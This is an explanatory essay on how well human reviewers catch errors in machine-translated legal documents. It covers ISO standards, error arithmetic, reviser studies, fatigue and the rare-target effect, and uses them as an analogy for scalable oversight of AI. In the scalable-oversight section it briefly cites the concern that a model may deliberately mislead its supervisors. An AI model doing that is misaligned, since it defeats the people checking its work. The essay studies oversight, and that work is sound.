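# Human checking of machine-translated legal texts as a test of scalable oversight

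## Translation review and the problem of supervising AI

Machine translation (MT) is translation by software, either by a dedicated translation system or by a general language model. Courts, public bodies and law firms use it for contracts, judgments and official letters, and rely on people to catch its errors, sometimes because a law requires a human check. People in the translation trade have measured how well such checking works since at least the 1980s. Their results bear on the newer AI safety problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check.

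In an invented example, a French company lets a shop to an English one, and the lease says: *Le Preneur ne peut céder le bail sans l'accord écrit du Bailleur.* This means that the Tenant may not assign the lease (hand it over to someone else) without the Landlord's written consent. Only the word *ne* marks the prohibition, because formal French often leaves out the *pas* that normally accompanies it. The translation software drops the negation and produces "The Tenant may assign the lease without the Landlord's written consent."

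That sentence is good English and a plausible clause, since some landlords do agree to such a thing. A reviewer who has the French next to the English can find the error if they notice *ne* in the middle of a forty-page document, but a reviewer who has only the English will see nothing wrong with the sentence. If the clause gets through, the tenant might hand the shop to a rival of the landlord two years later. The landlord then sues, but the judge reads no French and has the English version on file. Unless somebody goes back to the French, the landlord loses a right that the contract gave it.

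The source text is the original, here the French, and the target text is the translation. Comparative review means checking the target text against the source text, and unilingual review means checking the target text alone. The missing *ne* is a critical error, one that changes meaning in a way that could affect a right, a duty, a decision or someone's safety. Many translation errors are not critical. A clumsy phrase, for example, usually slows the reader by a second or two and loses nobody any money.

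### Post-editing and revision

Post-editing is correcting a machine translation to bring it to a required standard. The post-editor typically has the source text and the translation side by side and works through them one segment, usually a sentence, at a time. For each segment, they read the source and the translation and decide whether the two mean the same thing. They then keep the translation, correct it, or replace it with their own.

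Revision, which is checking and correcting a translation made by someone else, usually a person, resembles post-editing. But a reviser works after a translator who has already read the source and tried to say what it means, whereas a post-editor may be the first, and perhaps the only, person to read the source with the translation in mind. Do Carmo and Moorkens discuss this difference in *Differentiating editing, post-editing, and revision*, where they challenge the industry's view of post-editing as a cheap, low-skill kind of revision. They note that some translators regard it as translation with one more input.

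Both jobs start from wording that another person or a machine supplied, which creates a risk of anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring is the pull of a suggested answer on a reviewer's judgment. For example, a reviewer who has just read "may assign" may find it easier to see permission in the French as well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Two international standards govern this work for companies that choose to follow them. ISO 17100 (International Organization for Standardization, 2015) sets out requirements for translation services. It defines "revision" as a bilingual examination of the target text against the source, and "review", more narrowly than in everyday use, as a monolingual examination of the target text. Barros (2017), in *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services*, paraphrases the sequence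 the standard requires. The translator checks their own work. A different person then revises it against the source text, and the two can repeat the correction until the reviser is satisfied. A subject specialist reads the target text without the source only if the project specifications include that step.

ISO 17100 also requires the reviser to have all the competences of a translator, including research skills and knowledge of the subject field, and experience of translating or revising in that field. The reviser must also have a formal qualification or five years of full-time work as a translator. Somebody revising the lease should therefore have handled legal texts before. Practice can be looser. Barros, a senior reviser at the United Nations, found in 2017 that in its New York language services, only junior translators had their work revised by someone else.

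ISO 17100 excludes raw machine output followed by post-editing, which is covered by a separate standard, ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017). This standard distinguishes two levels of post-editing. Light post-editing aims at a text that is merely comprehensible, while full post-editing, which a lease would call for, aims at one comparable to a human translation. Yamada notes in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* that post-editors are required to have the same competences as translators, plus some knowledge of machine translation and its common errors.

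ISO 18587 does not require a second person to check the result. Nunziatini and Marg (2020), of the language-services company Welocalize, point out in *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels* that the standard sets no number of linguists and requires only a process to make sure that the final product meets the specifications. Many clients require a second check in their contracts, called a "4-eye process", and other standards can make it mandatory in fields such as patents and finance. Without such a clause, a translation agency could comply with ISO 18587 and send out the lease after only one person had compared it with the French. According to the Association of Translation Companies (ATC), the trade is still debating whether post-editing counts as revision or as a first translation that nobody has revised.

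The German standards institute, DIN (2026), issued a draft of the new edition in September 2026. The draft covers "non-human translation output" in general and gives revision its own clause. It has annexes on large language models and on quality estimation, which is software that predicts how good a translation is, or which words in it are wrong, without a reference translation. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, explains that the new edition puts more weight on the customer's requirements and on risk assessment, and adds guidance for deciding whether a text suits machine translation and post-editing.

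### Small errors in legal texts

Someone reading a news article can often work out a bad sentence from context and lose little, but in a contract the wording determines who owes what to whom. The dropped *ne* turned a prohibition into a permission but left the sentence grammatical. The same invented lease can illustrate four other errors.

The French clause *Le Bailleur doit réparer le toit* means "The Landlord shall repair the roof". Translating it as "The Landlord may repair the roof" turns a duty into a choice. The distinction matters enough that ISO 17100 opens by defining both verbs, with "shall" for requirements that permit no deviation and "may" for what is permissible. The French version of the standard uses *peut* for both "may" (permission) and "can" (ability), so anyone translating from the French has to work out from context which one the drafter meant.

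Mistranslated numbers are just as easy to miss. Suppose a French lease requires the tenant to give notice *quatre-vingt-dix jours* (ninety days, literally "four-twenties-ten" days) before leaving, and the translation omits *dix*, giving eighty days. A tenant who relies on the translation and gives notice eighty-five days ahead will think they are early when they are actually five days late.

A defined term is a word that the contract gives a fixed meaning and usually capitalizes. Suppose the lease defines *les Locaux*, "the Premises", as the shop and its storeroom, and makes the tenant responsible for keeping them in repair. Halfway through, the translation switches to "the Building". An English reader could reasonably ask whether the tenant must also maintain the flats upstairs.

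The hardest case is a term with no equivalent in the other legal system. French law treats a *fonds de commerce* as a bundle that includes a business's customers, trade name, equipment and right to the lease. English law has no single concept that matches. A translation that uses "goodwill" covers only part of the bundle, and a buyer who relies on it may misjudge what is for sale. The reviewer has to know both systems well enough to choose an imperfect English term and explain it.

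Some of these errors are easier than others to notice when reading only the English. The switch from "Premises" to "Building" is a visible inconsistency, and the notice period might conflict with a figure elsewhere in the lease. The lost negation, the weakened duty and the too-narrow "goodwill" create no such inconsistency.

### Scalable oversight

Developers train language models partly by having people compare or rate a model's answers, then pushing the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. This depends on the raters being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems well even where they outperform their supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the goal as supervision, such as labels, reward signals or critiques, that remains effective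 once models reach and pass broadly human-level performance. They expect that this will very likely mean "extracting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models", because a model may know things its supervisors don't, or may deliberately mislead them. Researchers can study part of the problem now through sandwiching, an experiment in which non-experts, with some form of help, supervise an AI and experts then judge the result.

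A lawyer who reads no French and receives a machine translation of a French lease is already in something like the position of a person supervising a more capable AI. The software is better at French than the lawyer. Its output is fluent, so the quality of the prose is weak evidence that the meaning is right.

Checking also takes time and money. Mossop (2007), in *Empirical studies of revision*, observes that comparative review doubles the amount of text to read, and that the reviser needs extra time to judge whether the translation reflects the meaning of the source. Clients use MT largely to save time and money, and a thorough comparison reduces both savings. Anyone paying people to check an AI system's work would face the same trade-off.

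The people who check translations differ in what they can verify. A specialised legal translator, or a lawyer trained in both systems, can establish what the French means and what the English ought to say. A bilingual person with no legal training may well catch the missing *ne* but still accept "goodwill". The judge in the example can tell only whether the English makes sense. Quality estimation might help the judge by marking doubtful words. The French landlord has the opposite difficulty if nobody there reads English, and might use back-translation, which means translating the English back into French and comparing the result with the original. Both aids usually come from other software, which can also be wrong.

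In translation, unlike in the supervision of far stronger AI, qualified people can still establish the right answer. This limits the analogy, but it also lets researchers count the errors that reviewers miss.

### The arithmetic of missed errors

Suppose a translation contains *N* errors before review. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects. Noticing an error and then replacing it with another wrong version doesn't count. The reviewer corrects *cN* errors and so leaves *N*(1 − *c*) of them. Reviewers also introduce errors of their own, and *i* stands for the number of those. The residual errors, meaning all the errors still in the text after review, then come to

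*N*(1 − *c*) + *i*.

With five errors and a correction rate of 85%, the reviewer leaves 0.75 errors on average. If they introduce one as well, 1.75 remain.

The value of *i* is not negligible. Mossop describes an experiment by Brunette, Gagnon and Hine (2005) in which professional translators revised texts in a variety of genres. Those working from English into French corrected 81 errors and introduced 89 when they revised without comparing the translation against the source. When they did compare, they missed fewer errors but introduced 113.

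Finding *c* requires *N*, which nobody knows in ordinary work. To get around this, researchers either have experts mark every error in the machine's output beforehand, or plant errors in a text and count how many the reviewers correct. These planted errors, called seeded errors, give an exact count, but they may be easier or harder to spot than the errors a machine makes.

Yamada takes the 85% professional benchmark from Comparin and Mendes (2017), a study of machine translations from English into Italian in which human post-editors correctly revised 85% of the errors. The figure is not specific to legal text, and it averages over errors of very different importance. Fluency errors decreased, but a relatively high number of accuracy errors remained. Accuracy errors matter most in a lease, so a reviewer's correction rate for critical errors could be well below their overall rate.

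*N* and *c* can also move in opposite directions. Yamada's students post-edited a Japanese machine translation of a Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. An earlier group had worked from an older system's output with 31 major errors, corrected about 78% of them and left 6.9 on average. The students worked from a newer system's output with 10 major errors, corrected 68% and left 3.2. The final text improved even though the checking got worse, so counting the errors in the finished document would not have revealed the decline.

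For a legal text, the chance that no errors remain may matter more than the average number left. If a reviewer catches each error independently with the same probability *c*, the chance of catching all *N* errors is *c* to the power *N*. At the professional benchmark of 85%, the chance of catching all five errors in a text is about 44%, so the reviewer would miss at least one more often than not, even before counting any errors they introduce.

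| Errors before review | All corrected, at 85% per error | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 44% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 4% | 36% | 82% |

Independence is a simplifying assumption that can make the estimated chance of a clean text too low or too high. A reviewer might be alert for some documents and exhausted for others. In the extreme case, they correct every error in 85% of documents and none in the rest, which gives the same correction rate but a clean text 85% of the time. Uneven difficulty can instead lower the chance of a clean text. Suppose every reviewer corrects four of the five errors because they are obvious, but each reviewer has only a 25% chance of correcting the fifth. The average correction rate is again 85%, since (4 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.85, but the text is clean only 25% of the time.

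The obvious remedy is to add a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 15% of errors, and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss a given error is 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%. Together they catch 97.75% of errors, and the chance of catching all five errors rises from 44% to about 89%. At the other extreme, if the second reviewer misses exactly the errors that the first one missed, the chance stays at 44%, and the client pays for a second review that finds no further errors.

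Reviewers who work separately can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. If a second reviewer separately checks the earlier text with four obvious errors and a subtle one, the chance that at least one of the two reviewers corrects the subtle error is 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or about 44%. That is better than the 25% chance with one reviewer, but it is half of what the client expected from the calculation that assumed equally difficult errors.

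Künzli (2006), as summarised by Mossop, observed something similar when ten professional translators revised a translation from French into German. The text was technical, not legal, and none of the ten specialised in technical translation. The draft offered four possible equivalents for one term. Only one reviser dealt with it correctly, by noticing that the term was a synonym for another one earlier in the same sentence. The other nine looked at it in isolation, searching term banks and Google. A pair chosen at random from the ten would have a one in five chance of including the reviser who got it right.

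The nine reviewers had made much the same mistake in much the same way, so more like them would have added little. A second check is worth more when the second person works differently from the first. For the lease, a French property lawyer might follow the translator, first asking on what conditions the tenant can assign it and then looking for the answer in both versions. Likewise, a quality estimation tool built on similar data to the translation system may miss the errors that the system tends to make.

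## Forty-four institutional translators revise a legal report

The 85% benchmark comes from machine translations of non-legal text. Prieto Ramos and Guzmán (2024), in *The impact of specialised translator training and professional experience on legal translation*, measured how well professionals correct a human translation of a legal text. They asked translators who work for international organisations to revise the Spanish version of an English report, and compared the results by what they had studied and how long they had worked with legal texts.

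### The task

The source text was 494 words of extracts from a small common law country's report to an international institution. It describes civil and criminal procedure in intellectual property cases. The researchers looked for a poor translation and used it unchanged, so none of the errors were planted. With the help of four legal translators, they settled on 12 errors that a reviser had to correct, or about one every 41 words. Nine involved legal concepts or legal phrasing. The other three were an inaccurately translated passage and two punctuation mistakes.

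The revisers saw the source text and its Spanish translation side by side in an online tool. They could look up anything but had to work alone, with a suggested maximum of about 75 minutes. Their brief was to correct errors and leave the style unchanged, and it did not specify whether a person or a machine had produced the translation.

Of the 44 participants, 17 worked for intergovernmental organisations such as the United Nations, 13 worked for EU institutions, and 14 were freelancers or temporary staff. The researchers sorted them into four groups: translation graduates who had specialised in legal translation, law graduates, translation graduates with no legal specialisation, and people with degrees in other subjects. They then split each group at three years of legal translation experience. The more experienced participants averaged 12.6 years, and the less experienced averaged 0.8.

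The sample probably makes revisers look better than they are. Translators with less legal training or experience were less willing to take part, perhaps because they felt unsure of themselves. The researchers also discarded three of the 47 revisions because the revisers had spent less than half the recommended time and made very few corrections. Excluding them makes sense in a study of competence, but an office that relies on revision also receives work from inattentive revisers.

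### Training and experience

The table gives averages per person. Justified changes include the corrections of the 12 errors and any other clear improvements.

| Group | People | Justified changes | Of the 12 errors, corrected | Missed | Unnecessary changes | Residual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal translation specialists, 3+ years | 10 | 15.7 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 15.0 | 3.7 |
| Legal translation specialists, under 3 | 5 | 13.4 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 |
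| Law graduates, 3+ years | 10 | 14.4 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 18.2 | 4.7 |
| Law graduates, under 3 | 2 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Other translation graduates, 3+ years | 5 | 13.2 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 5.0 |
| Other translation graduates, under 3 | 5 | 9.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Other degrees, 3+ years | 5 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Other degrees, under 3 | 2 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

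On average, the translators corrected 7.5 of the 12 errors (63%). The punctuation mistakes lowered that figure, since all but one of the translators left at least one of them uncorrected. For the nine legal errors, the group figures average 70%. (The paper's overall figure, seven out of nine, doesn't match its figures for the groups.) Experienced legal translation specialists corrected 80% of the legal errors, and experienced translators with degrees in other subjects corrected 53%.

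Training made more difference than experience. Among translators with the same training, the more experienced ones corrected half an error to one error more than the less experienced ones. Among experienced translators, the specialists corrected 2.5 errors more than those with degrees in other subjects. The order of the groups in between is much less certain. The experienced specialists and experienced law graduates differed by only half an error, with ten people in each group, and two of the other groups had only two members. People also choose what they study, so those who specialised in legal translation may have differed from the rest in other ways.

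Nearly half of all changes were unnecessary. The experienced law graduates made the most unnecessary changes and took about 100 minutes on average, against 82 for the experienced specialists. Most of the unnecessary changes did no harm. Revisers introduced only 18 errors among almost 1,400 changes, a far better record than the translators had in Brunette's experiment. But the experienced law graduates introduced seven of the 18, and six of those seven concerned legal content. In one case, the reviser replaced *abogado* (lawyer), a correct translation of "attorney-at-law", with *representante legal*, which can mean anyone with legal authority to act for another, such as a parent or a company director.

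Even the best of the 44 revisions corrected only 11 of the 12 errors in the text. That reviser, an experienced specialist, took 70 minutes and made 18 justified changes. An experienced translator with neither a law nor a translation degree made 17 justified changes but corrected only five of the errors. Both revisers would have looked hard-working to a client who saw the tracked changes.

### Two errors that look right

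In common law countries, a magistrate typically hears less serious cases in a lower court and may have no law degree. The translation had *magistrado*, which in Spain is a senior rank of judge. To a general translator, the two words look equivalent because both mean somebody who judges cases. The Spanish sentence is also grammatical, so a reader who doesn't know how the two court systems rank their judges has no reason to look the term up.

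The other error is in the passage on criminal proceedings, where "complaint" became *reclamación*, the word for a complaint to an airline about a lost suitcase, for example. The right word was *denuncia*, a report of an offence to the authorities. A general translator may have correctly used *reclamación* for "complaint" many times in other texts, so it looks right. To correct it, they have to know that a complaint in criminal procedure is an accusation that can start a case.

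Six of the seven translators with neither a law nor a translation degree overlooked these errors. The other groups missed them much less often. As with Künzli's ten revisers, a second person from the same group would have added little, and a legal specialist would probably have been a better choice.

These seven professional translators could read the source and consult any reference work, but they missed nearly half of the nine legal errors because they did not know which words to doubt. People who supervise an AI system in a field they don't know would have the same difficulty, even with every document and search tool available.

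They also could not tell that they were missing errors. After the task, participants rated the original translation out of five. The experienced specialists gave it 2.8 overall, while the experienced translators with degrees in other subjects gave it 4.2. One of the latter, who had corrected four of the 12 errors in 85 minutes, thought it was "the work of a specialised translator". Experienced translation graduates without legal training gave the lowest ratings, averaging 2.2. They could see that the text was bad but still missed more than four of the errors.

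Participants also had to guess whether a machine could have produced the translation. About two thirds said yes, including 14 of the 15 legal translation specialists. They were wrong, which suggests that professionals can't reliably tell a poor human translation from raw machine output. They may still be better at correcting one than the other, because people and machines may make different errors.

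### Differences between individual revisers

For *La revisión de traducciones jurídicas y la evaluación de su calidad*, Pontrandolfo (2017) had native Italian speakers revise the translation of a Spanish criminal judgment, following the method of Künzli's earlier study of ten translators. Prieto Ramos and Guzmán summarise the results for three of the groups, each with five people. Lawyer-linguists from the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose job requires a law degree and who had five to ten years of experience, did best. Translators with five to twelve years of experience but no legal training came second, and legally trained translators with one to five years came third.

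In the 2024 study, by contrast, new specialists slightly outperformed experienced generalists, correcting 8.0 errors against 7.6. Both comparisons involve only five people on each side, so they don't settle whether legal specialisation helps more than years of practice. In both studies, the group with both legal knowledge and long experience performed best.

Group averages can also hide large differences between colleagues. As head of the English translation division at the Council of the European Communities, Peter Arthern had to grade his revisers, but nobody in the division normally looked at a text after revision. Arthern (1987), in *Four eyes are better than two*, describes his solution. For each of 12 revisers, he went through their recent work until he had found 200 "interventions", meaning places where they had changed the translation or should have. He then calculated a score,

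*S* = *X* + *F*/2 + *U*/3,

where *X* is the number of substantive errors that the reviser left or introduced, *F* the number of formal errors, which do not distort the overall meaning, and *U* the number of unnecessary changes. A low score is good. The scores ran from 17 to 65 in 1977 and from 8 to 40 in 1980–81. The same six people took the top six places both times, so the differences were probably more than luck.

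In the second round, the number of substantive errors each reviser left or introduced ranged from one to 29. The texts varied from legislation to staff notes, and Arthern was the only judge, but his taste alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Under his formula, a reviser's score can improve even when substantive errors increase, which is a weakness for legal work. Between the two rounds, the total of the 12 scores improved from 343 to 308, while substantive errors rose from 88 to 154. One reviser went from four substantive errors to 11 but still improved from 19 to 14 by leaving fewer formal errors and making fewer unnecessary changes. Somebody choosing a reviser for a lease would do better to look at *X* alone.

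### Reading the translation first

Some of the variation between revisers may come from how they revise. Ipsen and Dam (2016), in *Translation Revision*, recorded the screens of nine people who had just finished a translation degree or were about to. They had 40 minutes to revise a 514-word Danish translation of a Spanish mobile operator's advertisement. The translation contained 45 errors, some of them seeded, and the revisers detected 51% on average. The five who started from the translation, either reading it through or reading each Danish segment before the Spanish one, detected between 49% and 80%, while the four who started from the source detected between 38% and 47%.

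Revisers who started from the translation detected 65% of the errors of accuracy and completeness, against 31% for the others. The gap was narrower for language errors in the Danish, 60% against 45%, though one might expect the habit to help mainly with those. Perhaps a reviser who already knows what a sentence is supposed to mean tends to read that meaning into the translation.

This result is tentative because it comes from nine revisers working on an advertisement, and they differed in more than the order of reading. All five who started from the translation went through the text more than once, while two of the other four went through it only once. On their first pass, the three best revisers also looked at the source only when something seemed doubtful, and they finished by reading the translation alone. That would be a risky way to check a lease, because an English sentence that missed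 a French *ne* would raise no doubt. Reading each English sentence first and then always comparing it with the French would avoid that risk and keep the possible benefit.

### The qualifications in ISO 20771

ISO's *Legal translation*, the 2020 standard numbered ISO 20771, sets requirements for individual legal translators and for the people who revise their work. A reviser has to meet at least one of the same five sets of criteria as a translator:

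- a degree in translation or languages, a postgraduate degree in law or another specialist legal field, and three years of full-time legal translation;
- a degree in law or another specialist legal field, and three years;
- a degree in translation or any other subject, and five years;
- a degree in any subject, a recognised professional certification as a legal translator, and three years;
- official authorisation as a legal translator under national rules, with no separate minimum of experience.

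Prieto Ramos and Guzmán call these criteria "considerably arbitrary". A graduate with a degree specialising in legal translation needs five years of practice, the same as a chemistry graduate, while a law graduate needs three and no training in translation. Prieto Ramos and Guzmán also cite a 2017 experiment by Orlando, in which 15 translation graduates without a legal specialisation translated a European arrest warrant better than 15 law graduates with good English.

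Their own data give only weak support for ranking law graduates lower. New specialists corrected 8.0 errors and new law graduates 7.5, but there were only two new law graduates, and experienced law graduates also corrected 8.0. The data are stronger evidence against the third route, which lets anyone with a degree in an unrelated subject qualify through five years of practice. Experienced translators with that background corrected half of the errors. A client who requires the ISO 20771 qualifications could therefore still get a reviser who accepts *magistrado*.

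To its credit, the standard also requires revisers to understand specialist legal content, though Curtis (2021) points out in *Is the Jury Still Out on ISO 20771?* that the standard does not specify how they should prove this. She also quotes a translator with 35 years of experience who could not qualify because they had no degree. The 2024 study can't show whether excluding such people is a mistake, since it grouped its participants by their degrees.

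Testing revisers directly would avoid some of these arguments. When the Council recruited revisers in the early 1970s, Arthern and his colleagues gave candidates difficult translations with planted errors and required at least 12 marks out of 20. *Translators' and revisers' competences in legal translation* (Parra-Galiano, 2021) suggests choosing a reviser who makes up for what the translator lacks. A translator with no legal training would then need a reviser who has it.

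ISO 20771 would not apply to the machine-translated lease, because the standard excludes machine translation, even with post-editing. A legal translator following it may consult a machine's suggestions while translating, but when a law firm has someone correct raw machine output, the relevant standard is ISO 18587.

### From a poor translation to good machine output

Twelve errors in 494 words is a lot, and a good translation system would probably make fewer. With fewer errors, the revisers might have caught a larger share, because they would have had more time for each. But errors also alert readers to look for more. Somebody who has just seen a legal "remedy" translated as *remedio*, a false friend, has good reason to distrust the next legal term.

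The errors would probably also be harder to correct. This translator got "appear before the Court" wrong, but a modern system would probably use the usual Spanish phrase. More of the remaining errors would resemble *magistrado*, which reads well and is wrong only on a point of law. Yamada's students, working on a non-legal text, corrected a smaller share of the errors when the machine made fewer of them.

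In *Quality is in the eyes of the reviewer*, Guerberof Arenas found that reviewers tended to agree on the number of errors in segments that people had translated without a suggested translation, but agreed weakly or not at all on machine-translated segments.

The study therefore probably overstates the share of errors that the same people would correct in good machine output, and understates the quality of their final text. Suppose that a machine version of the report contained only two errors, both as hard as *magistrado*, and that one in seven of the translators without legal or translation training corrected both, while the rest corrected neither. They would leave 1.7 errors on average, compared with seven in the real experiment. The final text would be much better, even though their correction rate would have dropped from about half to 14%.

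## Fatigue, time and rare errors

Translators often revise several texts in a day, and tiredness could lower their correction rate on the later ones. *The ethical dimension of translation revision. An empirical study* (Künzli 2007) gives more detail on the experiment in which ten professional translators revised a technical text translated from French into German. They revised that text, a manual for an avalanche safety net, as well as a judicial decision and a sales letter for wine. They thought aloud as they worked, at their usual workplaces and with their usual reference tools. Künzli told them that a translation agency wanted all three as express jobs. The texts came from Künzli's own work as a reviser, so the drafts were presumably human translations.

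A teacher of legal translation compared each revised version of the judicial decision with the draft. According to Mossop's summary of the results, only three of the ten revisers made more good changes than bad changes and omissions combined. That test is harsh because it counts every unnecessary change as bad. Every group in Prieto Ramos and Guzmán's study would have failed it on average, including the experienced legal translation specialists. More worryingly, four of Künzli's ten revisers left the text worse than the draft.

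The order of the texts seems to have mattered. Revisers who began with the judicial decision improved it, while those who finished with it made it worse. The reviser who did worst on the decision revised it last but ranked best on one of the other two texts, so a general lack of skill probably doesn't explain the result. Mossop suspects tiredness, partly because of recorded comments such as "I'm fed up".

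Ten people are too few to settle the matter. If three of them took the judicial decision last, and order made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the four who made the text worse is 1 in 30. That is low, but the experiment was not designed to test for fatigue, and anyone who looks through ten sets of results will probably find some striking pattern. Legal knowledge could also explain part of the result. Only four of the ten said they were familiar with legal translation, and they may not have been spread evenly across the orders.

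An order effect, even if real, could have causes other than fatigue. While revising the wine letter, several translators told themselves that an advertisement allows liberties, and one joked that she was going to "massacre" the text. A reviser who moves straight from the letter to a court decision may keep rewriting freely when the new text calls for restraint. A reviser on the third express job of the session may also be hurrying to finish.

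### Looking for fatigue in post-editing

A cleaner test would give translators the same kind of text for several hours and compare their work in the first hour with their work in the second and third. Mossop called for such a study in 2007, but nobody seems to have published one since, for either revision or post-editing. Researchers who compare translation systems sometimes shuffle the order of the texts so that fatigue affects every system equally. This makes the comparison fairer but does not measure fatigue.

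In *TranslationCorrect* (2025), 12 volunteers tried a post-editing tool and rated their workload, including effort and frustration, on a standard questionnaire. They found the work less demanding with the tool than with an Excel spreadsheet, particularly when the tool suggested where the errors were. But the ratings don't show whether the volunteers missed more errors towards the end of a session.

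### Interpreters and sustained attention

The evidence on time is more direct for simultaneous interpreters, who translate a speech while the speaker is still talking. Moser-Mercer (2005), in *Remote interpreting*, followed six interpreters through a three-day meeting in Geneva. Each worked some turns in the conference room and others from a separate site over a video link. Two experienced interpreters scored samples from different points in the turns, giving most weight to errors of meaning. In the conference room, quality held up throughout the usual 30-minute turn. Over the video link, it began to fall after 15 to 18 minutes and kept falling.

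In an earlier pilot study, Moser-Mercer, Künzli and Korac (1998) examined interpreters working longer turns than usual. Quality tended to fall after about 30 minutes, mostly because the interpreters made more errors of meaning. Their grammar and style hardly suffered. The 30-minute limit is approximate because the study had only five participants, as Korpal notes in *Interpreting as a stressful activity* (2016). If the pattern is real, a listener who doesn't know the original language would struggle to notice it, because a tired interpreter would sound about as fluent as a fresh one.

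The interpreters' feelings were a poor guide to their accuracy. In the 2005 study, they made significantly more errors over the video link, but neither their anxiety ratings nor their levels of the stress hormone cortisol differed significantly between the two settings. With only six people, the study could easily have missed a real difference in stress. Still, to find out whether its post-editors are getting tired, a translation agency would do better to count their errors than to ask them.

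Some courts deal with fatigue by having interpreters work in teams, so that one can rest or help while the other speaks. NAJIT's *Team Interpreting* (2026), a position paper from the US association of court interpreters and translators, recommends this as the most effective way to ensure accuracy and completeness. Practice still differs between US jurisdictions.

A limit for interpreters can't be applied directly to post-editors. An interpreter who loses concentration for five seconds may never hear what the witness said, while a post-editor can reread the sentence or take a break. Findings from classic experiments on sustained attention don't carry over directly either. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in those experiments watch for brief signals, whereas a radiologist can look at an image for as long as necessary. In this respect, a written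 translation is more like the radiologist's image than a brief signal.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays, at their own pace, for a letter T among many Ls. After one in four displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. People missed more Ts when their minds had wandered. They also missed a larger share of the Ts when only one display in ten contained one than when half did.

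### Why people miss rare errors

This second result, which psychologists call the prevalence effect, is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people in an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

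*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found that the effect also occurs among experts at work, in real breast cancer screening. The researchers added 50 positive and 50 negative cases to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, so half were positive. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the later reading.

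Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. Psychologists measure that ability as

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle.

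One hypothetical post-editor stops at 93% of the wrong sentences and 7% of the correct ones, while another stops at 70% and 0.75%. Both have a *d′* of about 2.95, so they are equally good at telling wrong sentences from correct ones, but the second needs stronger evidence before stopping. In 1,000 sentences with ten errors, the first finds about nine errors and stops at 69 correct sentences, while the second finds seven and stops at about seven correct sentences. Because each stop takes time, a deadline gives post-editors a reason to work like the second.

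Better machine translation could push people in that direction. A post-editor who finds something wrong in every other sentence expects more errors and looks for them. If 99 sentences out of 100 are fine, accepting the next one becomes a habit. If the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment applied to a translation of 1,000 sentences, the post-editor would miss 35 wrong sentences out of 500, 16 out of 100, or three out of ten. The final text has fewer errors as the translation improves, but each error is more than four times as likely to survive in the best translation as in the worst. If the dropped *ne* is one of the last ten errors, the reviewer is less likely to catch it than before, which leaves the landlord less protected. People who check an AI system that is usually right could have the same problem.

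Nobody seems to have tested the prevalence effect in translation. The lower correction rate of Yamada's students would fit the effect, but the newer system's errors may also have been harder to spot.

The effect may be weaker in translation than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told people after every display whether they had been right, and post-editors rarely get such prompt feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. Some misses in visual search may be slips of the hand by people used to answering "absent", which a post-editor can go back and correct. However, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, so experience may not offer much protection.

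In some sorting tasks without feedback, people can start to put borderline cases into a category as it becomes rarer. A post-editor who has found nothing wrong for an hour might likewise begin to "correct" acceptable phrases and perhaps introduce a few new errors.

Dewis and colleagues think that mind wandering explains much of the prevalence effect, though probably not all of it. This is plausible, since a long run of correct sentences is dull to check. But the group with rare Ts reported clearly more mind wandering only after displays that contained a T. Nobody could know in advance which displays those were, so people's minds should have wandered just as often on the others. Perhaps noticing a T made people feel that they had been concentrating. If so, some of the reported mind wandering resulted from missing the T rather than causing the miss.

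Reading also demands more than looking for a letter. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* describes earlier experiments in which people found spelling mistakes more easily than errors of meaning. Noise made them worse at finding errors that depend on context, but not at finding spelling mistakes. If tiredness or boredom reduces attention in a similar way, a post-editor might keep correcting typos long after they had stopped noticing that "may" should be "shall". This would fit the results from the interpreters, who made more errors of meaning but not of grammar.

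The prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts in which targets were frequent and people received feedback increased the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. Before a long document, a translation agency could similarly give post-editors a short practice text full of seeded errors, then show them what they had missed. The post-editors would probably query more correct sentences afterwards, but for a lease that may be acceptable.

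### Seconds per sentence

More time helps only some revisers. The two who spent longest on Künzli's judicial decision produced the two best versions, and the evaluator found both acceptable. But the two who spent the next longest produced two of the worst versions, both worse than the draft. How they used the time may explain the difference. The reviser who took longest went back over his changes and asked himself whether they were necessary. Lorenzo (2002) studied students working into a foreign language and found that the longer they spent revising, and the more they changed, the worse the result.

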